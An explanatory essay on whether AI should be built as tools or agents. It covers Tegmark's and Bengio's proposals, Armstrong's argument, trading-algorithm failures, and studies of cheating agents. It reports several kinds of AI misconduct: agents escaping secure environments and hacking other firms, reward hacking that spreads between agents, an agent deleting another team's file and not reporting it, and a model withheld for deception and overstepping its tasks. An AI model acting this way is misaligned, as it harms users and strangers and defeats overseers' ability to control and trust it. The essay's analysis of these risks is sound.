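The risk depends on the most capable and least supervised systems, and one of them could be enough to cause harm. Even if nine travellers in ten still book their own flights in 2030, an AI company could run thousands of agents on its own research without their consent. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies, which shoppers' reluctance to use agents could not have prevented.

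Armed forces are another buyer, and they may find it harder than travellers to refuse agents. A traveller who dislikes agents can spend an hour on a website instead, but a commander who insists on human approval may lose to an enemy who does not. Gwern describes how the US Air Force came to depend so heavily on drones that it struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee them, and sees signs that operational pressure was leading those overseers to approve decisions without really checking them. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

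Investors also look beyond current sales. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would have a present value of about $10 quadrillion. An investor who thinks it would be worth even a thousandth of that, $10 trillion, can put up with years of poor consumer sales.

### What weak demand could still do

Weak demand for agents would still reduce risk. OpenAI spends far more than it takes in and has to raise the difference. If few people pay for agents, raising that money gets harder and less of it goes into training the next model. Slower adoption also limits the damage from an undiscovered flaw, since fewer agents have access to email accounts and bank cards.

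Poor sales of AI agents to consumers would also give governments more time to write rules. Regulators needed thirteen years after their first ban on biased reservation displays to close some of the loopholes, and rules for AI agents will probably need revision as well. But the extra time helps only if governments use it, and poor consumer sales would do little to reduce what companies spend on coding agents.

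Slow adoption has one safety drawback because it leaves outsiders with less information about how agents fail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. About 43% of the reports involve "overeagerness", 17% involve destructive actions, and 3.4% describe severe or irreversible harm. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident, so the reports can't show how often agents fail. But people could only report these problems because the agents were available to the public. If a developer keeps an agent for its own use, it may be the only one who knows when the agent goes wrong.

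### Tegmark's tool AI

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to keep AI as a tool. He told an audience in Lisbon that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

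Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and today's military AI. The owner of a self-driving car delegates the choice of route and the driving to it, so Tegmark's proposal allows delegation as long as people can control the AI. It therefore doesn't require travellers to keep booking their own flights.

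Under Tegmark's plan, each country would set binding safety standards for AI, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft, with stricter standards for riskier products. Developers could sell any tool that met the standards. They could deploy AGI only after showing quantitatively that it was safe, and the riskiest development would also need approval. As an example of a demanding standard, Tegmark cites jet engines, whose permitted failure rate he puts below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

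Tegmark doesn't expect markets to do this on their own, and the record suggests he is right. Index funds stayed within narrow rules for decades, but those rules made them cheaper to run. A safety limit that makes an AI less useful or more expensive lacks that advantage.

Buyers also have little reason to pay for other people's safety. The expected loss in the cost comparison between self-service and delegation covers only the buyer's own losses. Suppose an agent saves its owner $15 on an errand but has a one in ten million chance of doing $1 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $100, but the owner still comes out $15 ahead. Only a law, or liability for the damage, would make the owner or the seller count that $100.

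### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. An ordinary language model instead learns first to predict what a person would write and then to give answers that people like.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the system's developers would label most of the training text as things that somebody said, and a small part, such as proved theorems, as fact. The system would have no goals of its own and would look for the explanation that best fits all of this text. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation may be that they share a false belief.

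Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, helping to develop more advanced AI safely, and serving as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent sent a payment or deleted a file, the guardrail would estimate the risk of harm and block the action if that risk exceeded a limit set by people.

Bengio's plan has since moved towards agents. He conceded in the interview that they are what "the world is demanding and building", and he now wants to build a safe one out of the predictor. The program would estimate how likely each available action is to meet both the user's goal and a safety goal, then take the action with the highest probability. This design restores execution, the second step that Karnofsky's tool leaves out.

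A program that searches through enough actions could find some that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. Bengio proposes that the predictor estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably. In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, published a mathematical safety case for the predictor, described in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Making a safety case for the predictor is easier than making one for an agent built on top of it.

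Money is the more immediate obstacle. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million, while building a model to match the best would cost billions. The $35 million is less than a thousandth of the gap between OpenAI's spending and its income this year. Wiblin asked why the big companies weren't investing if the approach might produce more capable AI. Bengio answered that they didn't really understand it, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that they were too absorbed in competing with one another to try a different approach.

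A guardrail has better commercial prospects than a pure predictor. A company that refunds botched orders saves money each time one is blocked, so it might well pay for a program that blocks them. But it would save nothing by preventing harm to people who can't claim compensation from it.

### Whether a planner would recommend becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool may not stay a tool even if its owner wants it to. Suppose the owner asks for the best realistic plan to achieve some goal with the available resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan might not say this openly, because the change could be a side effect of a long plan, or the plan could lead people to consult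 the tool constantly and do whatever it advises.

Readers of the post raised several objections. One argued that a tool with a limited task does the task and stops, as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Another reader expected future tools to grow out of earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents, and asked for a definition of when a tool becomes an agent. The discussion produced no definition and did not settle how far a toy example applies to real systems.

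The word "want" in Armstrong's title also makes the argument sound stronger than it is. A recommendation has no effect until somebody follows it, so an owner who reads and understands the plan can refuse it.

But owners may not want to refuse. If a traveller asks how to get the lowest fare to Boston, a chatbot could honestly advise letting an agent check prices every hour. One reader asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". The traveller in the routine flight example had a reason to drop the approval step once the agent became reliable enough. A series of such decisions can turn a tool into an agent without any hidden plan.

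*If Anyone Builds It* suggests another route, in which training systems for harder tasks makes them behave more like agents, whether or not their developers intended it. If so, a company that set out to sell a tool could end up building something more like an agent.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Trading firms handed decisions to fast programs long before shoppers could. On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the company's program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

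High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, as its owner had set it to do. In one 14-second period the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The exchange then automatically paused trading in them for five seconds, and the price began to recover. By then the fall had spread to individual shares, a few of which traded for a cent. Prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, over fake orders he had placed that day. How much each party contributed to the fall is still disputed.

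Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, after an ordinary mistake. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had copied new software to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers and missed the last. That server still contained an old, unused function, and the new software reused the setting that switched it on. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more, and Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Staff initially made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

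High-speed trading firms keep few people between their programs and the market, as Amdahl's law would predict. Gwern comments that those people then have trouble intervening before the losses grow.

### Many agents, one mistake

Shopping agents move less money per second, but most of their orders come through a few companies' products, and many agents may run on the same model. Human travel agents tend to make different mistakes from one another, but if an update caused one company's AI agents to misread a fare rule, all of its customers could buy the wrong ticket on the same afternoon. A shop's pricing error could also attract a million agents within minutes.

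Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents heard that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

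A family's shopping agent normally has no other agents to copy. The result matters more for companies that run many agents, where removing one bad piece of work may not be enough if other agents have already read it.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a security startup, began publishing its own tests of AI models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the cheating test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

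The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
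| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models' results show that delegating tasks to agents need not lead to cheating. But a cheating rate of 0.8% is still 8,000 times Tegmark's figure for jet engines. The comparison is rough, since a test run is not an hour of flight and most cheats are far less serious than an engine failure. The scenarios presumably give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rates on everyday errands may be lower.

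Buyers had little chance to take these differences into account before Gray Swan published them. A cheating agent appears to have succeeded, so a customer may prefer it to an honest agent that admits failure. InternetUA also reports that, in research Anthropic published in August, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and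 has the lowest cheating rate in the table.

This case is encouraging, but customers' preference for specialized tools had little to do with it. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release a new agent but held it back because of a standard it had set for itself. It also had to train the model before it could find the problem, and deciding not to sell a model doesn't in itself prevent staff from using it.

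### Seller's fees and unread approvals

Payments from sellers biased earlier services that acted for customers, through reservation displays and payment for order flow. They could bias AI agents too, potentially through a transaction fee on what people buy through Meta's Muse. A general agent would extend the bias to more kinds of purchases, because one company could steer its customers' choices of groceries, flights and insurance. If this steering added $5 to each of 200 purchases a year, a customer would pay an extra $1,000 without any single overcharge being worth a complaint.

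Approval steps offer some protection, but less as people get used to them. Gwern expects users to check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them, partly because the firm had not designed them as alerts.

If an agent places 200 orders a year and gets 1% of them wrong, its owner has to read a hundred approval screens, on average, to find one mistake, and will probably stop reading long before then. Both of the year's mistakes then go through, and if the owner asks for a refund, the company can point to a log showing that the owner approved them. An approval step can therefore shift the blame to users without giving them much control. Users would be more likely to read each request if the agent asked only about unusual or expensive orders, much as a corporate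 travel manager looks only at exceptions.

### If tools win

People can also follow a tool's advice without checking it, and then its mistakes have much the same effect as an agent's. Google Maps only suggests routes, but Gwern points out that the suggestions matter because so many drivers act on them. An app that sends thousands of cars down the same side street changes the traffic as much as if it were driving them. The drivers can slow one another down even though each is following the fastest route on the screen.

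Advice is also harder to check than it looks, because the tool selects what the summary includes. Gwern credits Armstrong with the point that a summary could leave out the drawback people would care about most, or make it look as attractive as possible. A user who picks from three options makes the final decision but may never learn of a fourth. Users can also lose the skill to judge advice, just as drivers can lose the ability to find their way without directions.

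Building tools instead of agents would do nothing to stop people who intend harm. Bengio told Wiblin he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the accident. Such a group could use AI for surveillance and propaganda while making every decision itself. Any agent that somebody built later could also use the better tools, consulting the same forecasts and plans as a human user.
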